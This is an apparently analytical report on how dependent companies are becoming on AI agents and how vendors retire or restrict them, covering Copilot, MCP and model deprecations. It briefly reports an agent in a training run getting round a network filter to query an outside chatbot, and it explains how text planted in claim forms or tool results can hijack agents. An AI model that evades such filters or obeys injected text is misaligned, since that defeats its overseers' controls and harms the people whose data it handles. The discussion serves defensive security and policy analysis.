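Staff habit is the most widespread kind of dependence. NHS England is giving Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and other staff, after a trial in which Microsoft (2026) says it saved people an average of 43 minutes a day. If everyone saved that much, the health service would lose the working time of about 48,000 full-time employees by turning Copilot off. That estimate is surely too high, since people who join a trial tend to be keener than those who receive the software later. Staff would still know how to do tasks such as writing letters themselves,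 so the work would slow down rather than stop.

A company may still struggle to stop its staff using AI, even if they could easily give it up. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that workers sometimes use AI for their tasks when their firm has not formally adopted it. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* summarises a briefing from the AIUC-1 Consortium, which promotes a security standard for agents. According to the briefing, 63% of employees who used AI tools in 2025 pasted sensitive company data into personal chatbot accounts. If a company withdrew its official AI tool, some staff would probably go back to private ones that it could not monitor.

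Connectors and prompts take longer to replace. Levi Strauss is bringing more than 1,000 specialised agents onto Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building them. Each agent needs written instructions, links to the company's systems and a way to check its answers. Levi's uses models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can probably swap models, but moving 1,000 agents off Foundry would be a much larger job. That move should still be easier than replacing an old claims screen, because the instructions are mostly in plain English and many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that other vendors' agents can also use.

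A standing permission stays in force between tasks, so an agent can act without someone signing in each time. Telefónica, the Spanish telecoms company, has put its first agents to work on critical network operations. That work requires some access to the systems that run the network, though Microsoft doesn't say what the agents may change. An administrator can revoke a permission in minutes, but it is harder to know which permissions exist and what will break without them. In the AIUC-1 briefing, only 21% of executives reported complete visibility of what their agents could access and do. Microsoft had the same difficulty with scanners that signed in with passwords nobody remembered setting.

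Jobs that a company has reorganised around AI are the hardest to return to their old form. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Sees Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerate as Copilot Usage Grows* reports that Unilever is automating order processing and disputes with its trade customers, and that Rolls-Royce uses AI in aircraft engine maintenance and supply chain planning. It does not say whether either company could still do this work the old way. That depends on whether the people who did it are still there and whether anyone has kept the old procedures up to date.

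The invented company's agent saves it $1 million a year, and a hijack would cost it $20 million. Suppose a security warning raises the chance of a hijack to 10% a year. The expected loss is then $2 million a year, so the company would be $1 million a year better off without the agent. If its former claims clerks still work elsewhere in the company, it can move them back and switch the agent off. If they have left, hiring and training replacements may take six months. At $500,000 a month in late payments and lost customers, switching off would cost $3 million, which the company would need three years to recover.

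If the company's accounts also included the $80 million of harm to its customers and suppliers, switching off would pay for itself in four months.

Companies can still depend on software written by coding agents after they stop using the agents. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing itself with these tools. The programs built this way are new line-of-business applications. A company that stopped using the coding agent could keep running them, but it might have nobody who understood how they worked, like the company whose overtime page was still in use after its author was gone.

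### Copilot and Copilot Studio

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the closest parallel to the earlier cases because Microsoft sells it to largely the same companies that depended on Internet Explorer, macros and Exchange. Microsoft first reported the number of paid Copilot seats in January 2026, when it had 15 million among 450 million commercial subscribers. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*, notes that the figure excludes consumer subscriptions. The number of paid Copilot seats had passed 30 million by July. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*, puts paid Microsoft 365 seats at 470 million in October, so roughly one seat in sixteen had Copilot.

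The number of paid seats does not show how many people use the software. Microsoft told investors in July that average weekly engagement with Copilot was "on par with Outlook and Teams", but did not explain how it measured engagement. In October it reported that daily users had grown more than fivefold in a year, according to Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*. The article gives no number of users, so the growth could have started from a small base.

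Copilot has the same access as the person using it, so it can find files that the person could open but never knew about, such as a spreadsheet that someone shared with the whole company in 2017. Copilot is quick to deploy because nobody has to grant these permissions one by one, but this also means that nobody reviews them.

Microsoft has extended the same approach to its business applications. Dynamics 365, which companies use for sales, finance and supply chains, now offers agents more than 650,000 actions. The agents work under the same rules, permissions and audit trails as any other user, so an agent should not be able to do more than the employee could. But companies set those permissions with people in mind. A purchasing clerk may have the right to change any supplier's bank details because her manager knows she telephones the supplier first. An agent with the same right would not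 routinely make that check unless its instructions or the software require it.

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets people make agents by describing in ordinary language what the agent should do, pointing it at documents and picking connectors from a list. An office manager who once recorded a macro to copy branch totals can now build an agent that reads the branches' emails and enters the totals. Like the macro, the agent starts as one person's solution to a tedious job, and colleagues come to rely on it without the company deciding to adopt it.

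The maker of an agent can also let it use her own sign-in for a connected system. Suppose a payroll clerk builds an agent that tells staff how much leave they have left, and connects it to the personnel database with her own account. Everyone who asks the agent a question reaches the database through her access, including anyone who can trick it into answering questions about something other than leave. When she leaves her job and the company closes her account, the agent stops working. Somebody has to find out why, and the quickest repair is to connect it through another employee's account.

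Microsoft launched Agent 365, a service for tracking and controlling agents, in the spring of 2026. It had nearly 40 million agents registered "across tens of thousands of companies" by July and more than 50 million by October. The service lets administrators keep a list of their company's agents, whereas most companies had no list of their macros.

The July count works out at between about 400 and 2,000 agents per company. A few very large companies may account for most of them, as with Forrester's average of 1,678 old applications. Microsoft doesn't say how many of the agents ran in the past month, how many were built for a demonstration and then forgotten, or how many were made by someone who still works at the company. An estimate of the number of agents without an owner would help predict future trouble, but the AIUC-1 briefing doesn't give one either. It estimates that the average enterprise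 uses 1,200 unofficial AI applications, but that figure may be unreliable, because the consortium wants companies to adopt its standard and unofficial applications are hard to count.

### Why some people expect lock-in

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has found prompt injection flaws in many AI products, argues that companies are getting used to a danger they have not removed. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes the central passage of his essay. The phrase "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage easier to accept.

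Rehberger sees the same process in companies that let a model's output trigger important actions, although the model may not follow its instructions reliably, especially under attack. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the companies relax or drop human checks, mistaking "the absence of a successful attack" for good security. Willison shares the worry and asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection until it causes economic harm that makes headlines.

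A year without incidents is weak evidence that an agent is safe, because it may only mean that nobody attacked it. Even if 20 attackers each made one attempt, with the 3% success rate from Gray Swan's competition, there would be a 54% chance that all of them failed, assuming the attempts were independent. The company might then conclude that it could do without the clerk who checks the agent's work.

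That decision turns an accepted risk into lock-in. While the clerk still checks the agent's output, she knows the job and can take it over. Once the company gives her other work, it loses the check and, after a while, the ability to do without the agent. Rehberger's argument is about safety culture and does not need this step, but the step explains how a company could become dependent without anyone choosing it.

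There is some evidence that companies are deploying agents faster than they are protecting them. In the VentureBeat survey of 100 technical decision-makers, most of those without dedicated defences could not say clearly when they would buy any. The survey was small, and an organisation can be careful without buying a separate product, for instance by limiting what its agents may do.

Sellers and consultants also describe a growing dependence, but regard it as good news. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called the rise in companies giving Copilot to most of their office staff "a signal of how central Copilot has become to their operations". Michael Chui of McKinsey writes that companies increasingly treat spending on chatbots and similar tools as a necessary cost of doing business, like office software. If he is right, flat earnings would do little to prevent lock-in, because few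 companies check whether tools they consider necessary, such as email, pay for themselves.

MarketBeat's *Microsoft’s Copilot Daily Users Surge 5-Fold as Outage Hits Cloud Metric* reports that Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, expects lasting spending to go to the platform that coordinates different models and holds a customer's business context, rather than to any one model. Nadella likewise told investors that every model in Microsoft's new system is replaceable. This should make customers less dependent on a single model maker and more dependent on Microsoft.

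For safety, though, a company's ability to change suppliers matters less than its ability to stop using agents, because it would still have the same weakness if it moved its agents from Copilot to a competitor.

The closest thing to a direct measure of dependence comes from a business lobby, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Its *Empowering Small Business* (2026), as reported in Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026), found that 78% of small firms that use AI say limiting their access to it would slow their growth, and 75% say it would hurt their bottom line. The Chamber campaigns on AI regulation, and a question about "limiting access" encourages owners to imagine a new law. The owners were predicting losses they had not suffered. Still, the shares are large, and vendors and politicians will hear such answers whenever somebody proposes restricting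 a feature.

### Evidence that most companies could still stop

Most companies do not yet use AI enough to be locked in. In McKinsey's survey, 56% of respondents whose organisations use AI say their organisation is still experimenting or piloting. Althoff himself says adoption is at an early stage in core business processes such as supply chain management. In the Census working paper, 57% of firms using AI use it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% use it only to help staff with tasks, not to take tasks over.

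Job figures are the most direct evidence of whether a company could go back to the old way of working, and they show few cuts so far. In McKinsey's survey, 14% of respondents at organisations using AI say it helped shrink the workforce in the past year, while 32% had predicted a decline in the 2025 survey. The Census paper finds that AI led to job cuts at 2% of firms, and in Goldman Sachs's survey 6% of the owners using AI had cut staff. Most firms probably still employ the people who did the work before.

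But total headcount can hide the change. A claims department may keep all its people and move them to other work, and in three years those who knew the old procedure may have retired or forgotten it. A better sign is whether a company has redesigned its work. About a quarter of McKinsey's respondents say their organisation has fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI. Among the 6% who report the largest gains, the figure is nearly three-quarters, up from 55% a year earlier. Across the two groups combined, about 28% of respondents whose organisations use AI report such a redesign.

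The companies that gain most from AI seem to be those that would find it hardest to withdraw. In McKinsey's survey, they were three times as likely as the rest to be scaling agents in most business functions. Respondents judged their own organisations, and only 92 fell into the high-gain group, so the exact shares are uncertain. But the pattern makes sense, because an agent can't save much money unless someone has built a procedure around it.

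Poor returns give the other companies a reason to stop using AI agents. Duprey (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Just Revealed 50 Million AI Agents*, reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will scrap many AI projects because their value is unclear. However, 60% of McKinsey's respondents expect their organisation to increase its investment in AI over the next year. Companies that cancel weak pilots can still come to rely on the projects they keep.

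Companies seem better at predicting whether they will start using AI than how far it will change their work. About 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and actual use by the end of June matched the plans (Federal Reserve, 2026). Respondents to McKinsey's survey, however, expected more than twice as many workforce declines as they later reported. The share that see staff cuts in the coming year may therefore be lower than the 39% that now expect them, but even half of that 39% would be more than the share that reported cuts in the past year.

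Averages also understate the pressure on vendors. Microsoft says the number of customers with more than 50,000 Copilot seats rose eightfold in the year to October 2026. HSBC has committed to 200,000 seats and Volkswagen is deploying 300,000. Some large customers are buying Copilot as part of a bundle. EY has given 400,000 employees Microsoft's E7 suite, which combines Copilot with sign-in, security and agent-control products. EY could turn Copilot off and keep using the rest, but it would still be paying for Copilot.

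The public record seems to contain no well-documented cases of a company trying to switch off an AI agent after a security warning, whether it failed or found it easy. Such cases would be direct evidence of how much businesses depend on agents. The surveys mostly cover starting and expanding the use of agents, and the companies Microsoft names to investors are its successes. A company that could not turn off an agent it knew to be unsafe would also have good reason not to announce it.

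An outage of Microsoft 365 in late 2026 briefly cut companies off from Copilot, which no customer has reported switching off by choice. Althoff apologised and said that neither a cyberattack nor AI had caused the outage, and that service had returned by the time US markets opened the next day. Customers in Europe and Asia fared worse. But the outage is weak evidence of how much businesses depend on Copilot, because it also affected other parts of Microsoft 365, and losing email disrupts a company more than losing Copilot's summaries.

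The best evidence that companies can hold back on AI is that cost already limits how much some of them use it. One in five of McKinsey's survey respondents say operating costs have constrained their organisation's use of AI, and about one in ten say so of agents. A company that can limit its agents because of cost can presumably also limit them because of an attack. But holding back an expansion is easier than stopping an agent that already handles orders, and McKinsey does not separate the two.

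A company can find out whether it depends on an agent by switching the agent off for a while, as Microsoft planned to do with password sign-in for selected customers. The test would have to last at least a month to include the closing of the accounts. A company that can't go that long without the agent already depends on it.

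## What AI vendors keep compatible and what they switch off

AI vendors have retired products much faster than Microsoft and Oracle retired theirs. OpenAI ended a set of tools for building assistants in August 2026, a year after it warned customers, while Microsoft has repeatedly postponed the end of password sign-in for scanners. This speed is the best evidence that AI agents may prove easier to withdraw than Internet Explorer or Java applets. But vendors have usually replaced one AI product with another that attackers can hijack in the same way.

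### How a connector works

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which began at Anthropic, is the common standard for connectors. Suppose an insurer wants an agent to look up claims. A developer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that offers tools such as "find claim" and "add note". A clerk's AI application gets the tools' names and descriptions from the server and passes them to the model. When the model chooses a tool, the application sends the server the tool's name and the details it needs, such as a claim number. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the application adds to the text the model reads.

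That last step leaves room for indirect prompt injection, because anything a claimant typed into the claim form reaches the model too.

Developers were downloading the main MCP software kits nearly half a billion times a month by July, according to the release post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a figure of over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems often fetch the same kit each time they build a program. Still, millions of people use the 950 or more servers in Claude's directory every day, and the monitoring company Honeycomb says agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service. A change that breaks connectors would now disrupt many businesses.

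### What the maintainers replaced

MCP's maintainers have revised the standard four times since its first version in November 2024. Early on, they removed features quickly. In March 2025 they added batching, which let an application send several requests in one message (Model Context Protocol, 2025, March change log). They removed it 84 days later, in June, with no deprecation period (Model Context Protocol, 2025, June change log).

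| Feature | What the maintainers did | What happens to the old behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| First method of reaching remote servers | Replaced it in March 2025 | Still in the standard in July 2026, awaiting removal |
| Batching | Added it in March 2025, removed it in June 2025 | No deprecation period |
| Sessions and the opening handshake | Removed them in July 2026 | Works only between programs that still support an older version |
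| Sampling, by which a server borrows the application's model | Deprecated it in July 2026 | Stays until at least July 2027 |
| An older way for applications to register with a sign-in service | Deprecated it in July 2026 | Stays until at least July 2027 |

Until July 2026, an application and a server began by exchanging messages and then kept track of each other in a session. Sessions made it harder for a busy company to spread requests among its many copies of a server. Now each request carries everything the server needs, so any copy can answer it. The maintainers made the change for reliability and growth. They admit that it will mean some work for developers, especially those who relied on sessions.

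An insurer whose contractor wrote a claims server in 2025 may not notice at first that the Model Context Protocol has changed. The protocol's specification describes how a new program can work with an older one that expects the handshake. If the two programs have no protocol version in common, the claims clerk gets an error. The insurer therefore relies on the maker of its AI application to keep supporting the old version, much as companies relied on Microsoft to keep Internet Explorer's old document modes. The protocol's maintainers have not decided how long the main software kits must support each version.

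Under the Model Context Protocol deprecation policy, adopted in 2026, a feature stays in the standard for at least twelve months after the release that deprecates it. Official software kits must mark the feature as deprecated in their next release and should show a warning when a program uses it. The Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) page lists each such feature with its replacement and earliest removal date. Microsoft has given customers who need MSHTML less information.

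Large companies that build on MCP pushed for this. At a meeting in New York in March 2026, they described supporting past versions indefinitely as "corrosive tech debt". They had to maintain the code that keeps other people's old programs working. Microsoft's largest customers owned the old applications, so they wanted old behaviour kept. The insurer with the 2025 claims server was probably not represented in New York. If enough customers like it complain, AI vendors may change their minds about removal.

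The length of the notice also suggests growing dependence. In 2025 the maintainers could drop batching after 84 days, and a year later they promised at least a year's notice for everything. They did not promise longer partly because the field moves so fast. A deprecated feature can still stay much longer than a year, and by July 2026 the maintainers had removed nothing under the policy. Their documents also conflict on when the first remote connection method can be removed. According to the release post, it has another year, but in the registry it becomes eligible for removal three months after the policy became final.

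The maintainers can shorten the twelve months to ninety days for an active security risk, which they define as a flaw with a published warning or known attacks and no way to reduce the danger while the feature stays. Prompt injection might meet that definition if attackers began using it widely. But the attack arrives through tool results, and MCP would have no purpose without them. The rule can therefore help with a flawed sign-in method or message format, but not with prompt injection.

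### Sign-in checks that remain optional

The first version of MCP had no full scheme for checking who was connecting to a server. The March 2025 revision added one based on OAuth, the token system that Microsoft uses for Exchange Online. That June, the maintainers required applications to state which server each token is for, so that a malicious server could not collect tokens that work elsewhere. In July 2026 they banned applications from reusing their credentials with a different sign-in service. According to the change log, Model Context Protocol (2026), applications must also check which service sent a sign-in response if the response names one.

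Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still makes the scheme optional, recommending it for remote servers that check who is connecting and advising against it for servers on the user's own computer. There are reasonable grounds for this, since a server that gives out train times doesn't need a sign-in, and a local server already runs under the employee's account. But a developer in a hurry can also connect a payroll database to the internet with no check and still comply with the standard. A stricter standard could require the check and make developers of public servers turn it off deliberately, which is how CISA wants vendors to handle defaults.

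Even a strict sign-in check would not stop prompt injection. The token shows that the agent is acting for the clerk. If hidden text in a claim form hijacks the agent, the agent still has a valid token, so its request passes the check.

### The dispute over local servers

Anthropic has defended one risky part of MCP as intended behavior. An AI application starts a local MCP server by running a command stored in its settings. The security company OX Security told Anthropic that this can be any command the operating system will run. Someone who can change the setting can therefore run their own program with the employee's rights, as a malicious ActiveX control could.

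SoftwareSeni, a software company, reports that Anthropic called this "expected behavior". Anthropic holds that local connections are for trusted computers, that a developer who enters a command means to run it, and that the application's developer must filter untrusted input. It later added to its security policy that such connections "should be used with caution". OX replied, "This change didn't fix anything." Anthropic declined to change the protocol and did not object to OX publishing its findings.

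Anthropic is right that a program whose job is to start other programs has to run commands. A fixed list of permitted commands would block many legitimate servers, especially ones that companies write for themselves. This argument is weaker when the setting comes from an outside source, such as a file in a downloaded project or a web form. The argument also assumes that the agent cannot change its own settings. If it can, a hijacked agent could add a command that gives the attacker much wider access to the computer.

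OX mainly argues that Anthropic should do the repair, because a change to the official software would protect many applications at their next update, whereas some developers will forget to filter the input if each has to do it. SoftwareSeni reports more than 7,000 MCP servers and 14 CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of security flaws. These figures support OX's point that the problem recurs, though the server count doesn't show how many of them attackers could reach. A sensible compromise would be for the official software to ask before running an unfamiliar command and let administrators approve the commands their company needs.

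When MCP was new, Anthropic had the incentive Anderson described, to avoid strict rules that might put developers off. Its incentive may be different now, because a change could break the thousands of existing servers that start this way.

### Retired models and tools

OpenAI's Assistants API (an interface through which one program uses another) let other companies' software use assistants whose instructions and conversations OpenAI stored. OpenAI told developers on 26 August 2025 that it would end the service in a year (*Deprecations*), and it did so on 26 August 2026 (*Assistants migration guide*). An automated answer on Microsoft Q&A (2026), quoting Microsoft's documentation, gives the same retirement date for the version Microsoft sold through its own cloud.

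| What OpenAI is retiring | Notice given | Shutdown date | Notice period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants API | 26 August 2025 | 26 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Preview model for operating a computer | 22 April 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 3 months |
| Agent Builder | 3 June 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 6 months |
| Reusable prompts | 3 June 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5 and o3 in the API | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
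| GPT-4o in the API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |

These dates are firm compared with those in the earlier cases, but much of the burden has fallen on customers. OpenAI's guide advised developers to turn their old assistants into reusable prompts, but OpenAI then decided to retire those too. A company that followed that advice at the last moment has 96 days before it must move again.

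OpenWidget, which makes a chat tool for websites, decided to turn off its AI assistant rather than migrate it. It told customers on 19 August in *Our OpenAI Assistants Integration Is Going Away* (2026), six days before the planned shutdown, and said they would lose access to the assistant's chat history. The rest of the product kept working, so the companies using it probably went back to answering visitors themselves or found another tool.

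OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before switching off a generally available model and three months for a specialised version. Notice for preview models may be as short as two weeks, and OpenAI advises against using them for critical work. It may give less notice when safety or legal compliance requires it. OpenAI gave GPT-4o users three months, which seems to fall short of its six-month minimum, and it gives no reason in its list.

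Anthropic now promises less notice before retiring a model. An older edition of its *Model Deprecations* promised six months' notice and said each model would remain available until a named date at least a year after launch. The current edition, *Model deprecations*, promises at least 60 days' notice. If customers' dependence were already forcing vendors to keep old models, the notice period should have become longer.

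AI vendors have a strong reason to retire old models because each one costs them money to run. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of offering models grow roughly in proportion to their number, and that it has to retire old models to release new ones. Microsoft also pays to repair MSHTML, but MSHTML runs on customers' computers. An old AI model takes up expensive computers that the vendor could use for a newer model.

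Replacing a model is also usually easier for customers than replacing an old application. Make, which lets customers link programs into automatic workflows, warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. It told customers to select a newer model in each affected step. That may take a few minutes, though the new model can respond differently to the same instructions. OpenAI advises developers to run typical requests through the old and new models and compare the results before switching.

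Companies that train a version of an OpenAI model on their own examples have more to lose, because OpenAI shuts down these versions along with the model they are based on. An insurer that had trained GPT-4o to write letters in its house style would lose its version in January 2027. From 6 January, it also could not train a replacement through OpenAI's self-service system.

### Longer terms for business customers

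Business customers often get more time than the public. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back after some paying users said they needed more time or preferred its style. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using it until 3 April in custom versions of ChatGPT, which companies set up for particular tasks. Programs that used it through the API could continue until January 2027. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026 and will leave the API in April 2027.

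Some developers may also be able to keep running a retired OpenAI model past its shutdown date by arranging with the company's sales staff to reserve computers for their own use. HARMAN did something similar for Flash. OpenAI does not publish the price or the number of customers who have done this. A few private copies would not endanger the public much, but they could keep a model in use long after others had moved to one that resists attacks better.

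Some developers still ask OpenAI to reverse model retirements. In a November 2026 thread on the OpenAI Developer Community forum, a poster asks the company to keep two old speech models because users are attached to their voices. Such requests are milder than the complaints about Office macros. In other threads, developers ask OpenAI to clarify shutdown dates or ask which model to use next, so at least some seem to be planning around the retirements.

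### Sudden withdrawals

Some products became unavailable with much less warning in 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, and customers soon lost access to it for about 18 days. Few could have built much on such a new model, so this is weak evidence of how they would cope with losing one they had used for years.

In August, OpenAI said it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had just bought. SpaceX also offers the rival Grok models. OpenAI proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, 76 days later. The decision shows that a vendor may cut off a large business customer when that serves its own interests. It is weaker evidence of whether a vendor would do the same to protect outsiders, when the vendor would bear the loss.

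In September, OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got round a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Press reports described a pause in training, but it is unclear whether paying customers lost any tools. Stopping its own research may have cost OpenAI a great deal, but it did not require persuading thousands of insurers to change how they handle claims.

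No vendor seems to have withdrawn a product from business customers because of prompt injection, or turned off a popular agent feature over customers' objections because outsiders could hijack it. The Cursor decision followed a purchase, and the problem OpenAI described in September was its agent's own behaviour. The reasons in OpenAI's list of retirements include newer models, falling use and a simpler choice for developers. When researchers reported injection flaws such as EchoLeak, vendors repaired the particular route and left the product running. That was reasonable for flaws that nobody was known to have exploited.

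Vendors can replace a model or a message format quickly because the customer's work continues afterwards, but turning off an agent's ability to read outside mail would stop that work. A claims agent has to read claimants' letters, and nothing else is ready to do that job, just as nothing is ready to replace password sign-in on the scanners that still depend on it.

### The limits administrators can set

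Companies can restrict agents without waiting for a vendor to withdraw anything, and several of the 2026 changes to MCP make this easier. Each remote request now includes the tool's name where a company's network equipment can read it without opening the whole message. An administrator could allow "find claim" and block "change bank details" for every agent in the company. This resembles Edge's site list, except that the rules apply to tools instead of addresses.

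Such a list limits the damage a hijacked agent can do, but the agent can still misuse any tool on it. With "add note" alone, an attacker could put false information into a claim for an employee to act on later. The server's developer chooses the tools' names and can change what a tool does while keeping its name. The developer also writes the MCP labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive.

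Tokens can carry narrower permissions. A clerk's agent might start with permission to read files but not to change them. If it later needs to save a letter, the server refuses and identifies the missing permission, and the application can ask the clerk to grant it. The new token adds this permission to the old ones, so an agent's access tends to grow as it takes on more tasks and may become much broader than what the administrator first set.

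Under the July 2026 rules, a server can also ask for confirmation by replying that it needs more information, and the application then resends the request with the user's answer. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this before an agent creates a project that costs money or runs a command that deletes data. Because the server decides when to ask, a hijacked model cannot skip the question. The protection still depends on the application showing the question to a person who still reads such requests.

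Anthropic now lets a company's administrator approve a connector once for the whole organisation. Staff get it through their groups in the company's sign-in system, and Claude connects it the first time they log in. The company can then see its connectors and turn them off in one place, which would have helped with the forgotten macros and scanners. Group-wide approval can also give a connector to people who never needed it. If 2,000 employees are in the group but only 150 handle claims, attackers can target 2,000 people's agents instead of 150. Microsoft did much the same when it put the "Reload in IE mode" button on everyone's toolbar.

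Suppose the invented company's agent, which saves it $1 million a year, has a 2% chance of being hijacked each year. The company's own expected loss is $400,000 a year, so it keeps the agent. Including the $80 million of harm to others raises the expected loss to $2 million a year, so switching the agent off would be better overall. If a tool list and confirmations cut the chance to 0.5%, the total expected loss falls to $500,000 a year, and keeping the agent makes sense even after counting the harm to others.

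On those figures, the controls have the same effect that a good site list had for Internet Explorer. They make the risk small enough to accept, which removes the main reason to end it. If 1,000 similar companies made the same choice, about five would be hijacked every year. The calculation also depends on the risk staying at 0.5%. Each new tool on the list or permission on a token raises it a little, and the administrator who first worked it out may have left by then.

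### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

The simplest limit is to block the product. In December 2025, Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. Thurrott's *Gartner* explains that these browsers have a sidebar that can summarise the page a user is viewing and interact with it. According to Gartner's report, they can also operate websites and carry out transactions for the user.

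Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers in *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that its reasons included indirect prompt injection, stolen passwords, agents that buy the wrong thing, and staff telling the browser to complete their security training for them. The magazine describes the block as lasting until companies can manage the risks adequately. The analysts say only that security chiefs must block AI browsers "in the foreseeable future" in the passage quoted by TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*.

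Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) accepts the concern about default settings but calls a blanket ban futile because the technology has already spread throughout companies. Staff who lose an official tool may turn to private ones, which is a reason to offer a restricted alternative, such as an agent that works without the user's logins. A block on company computers would still keep the browser away from most of the important accounts.

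Gartner could give this advice because few companies yet needed an AI browser for their daily work. Following similar advice about Internet Explorer in 2003 would have stopped payroll at many firms. A separate browser is also easier to block than an agent inside software the company already uses. A company that blocks Atlas may still have Copilot reading email from outside, and far more of its staff would notice if that stopped.
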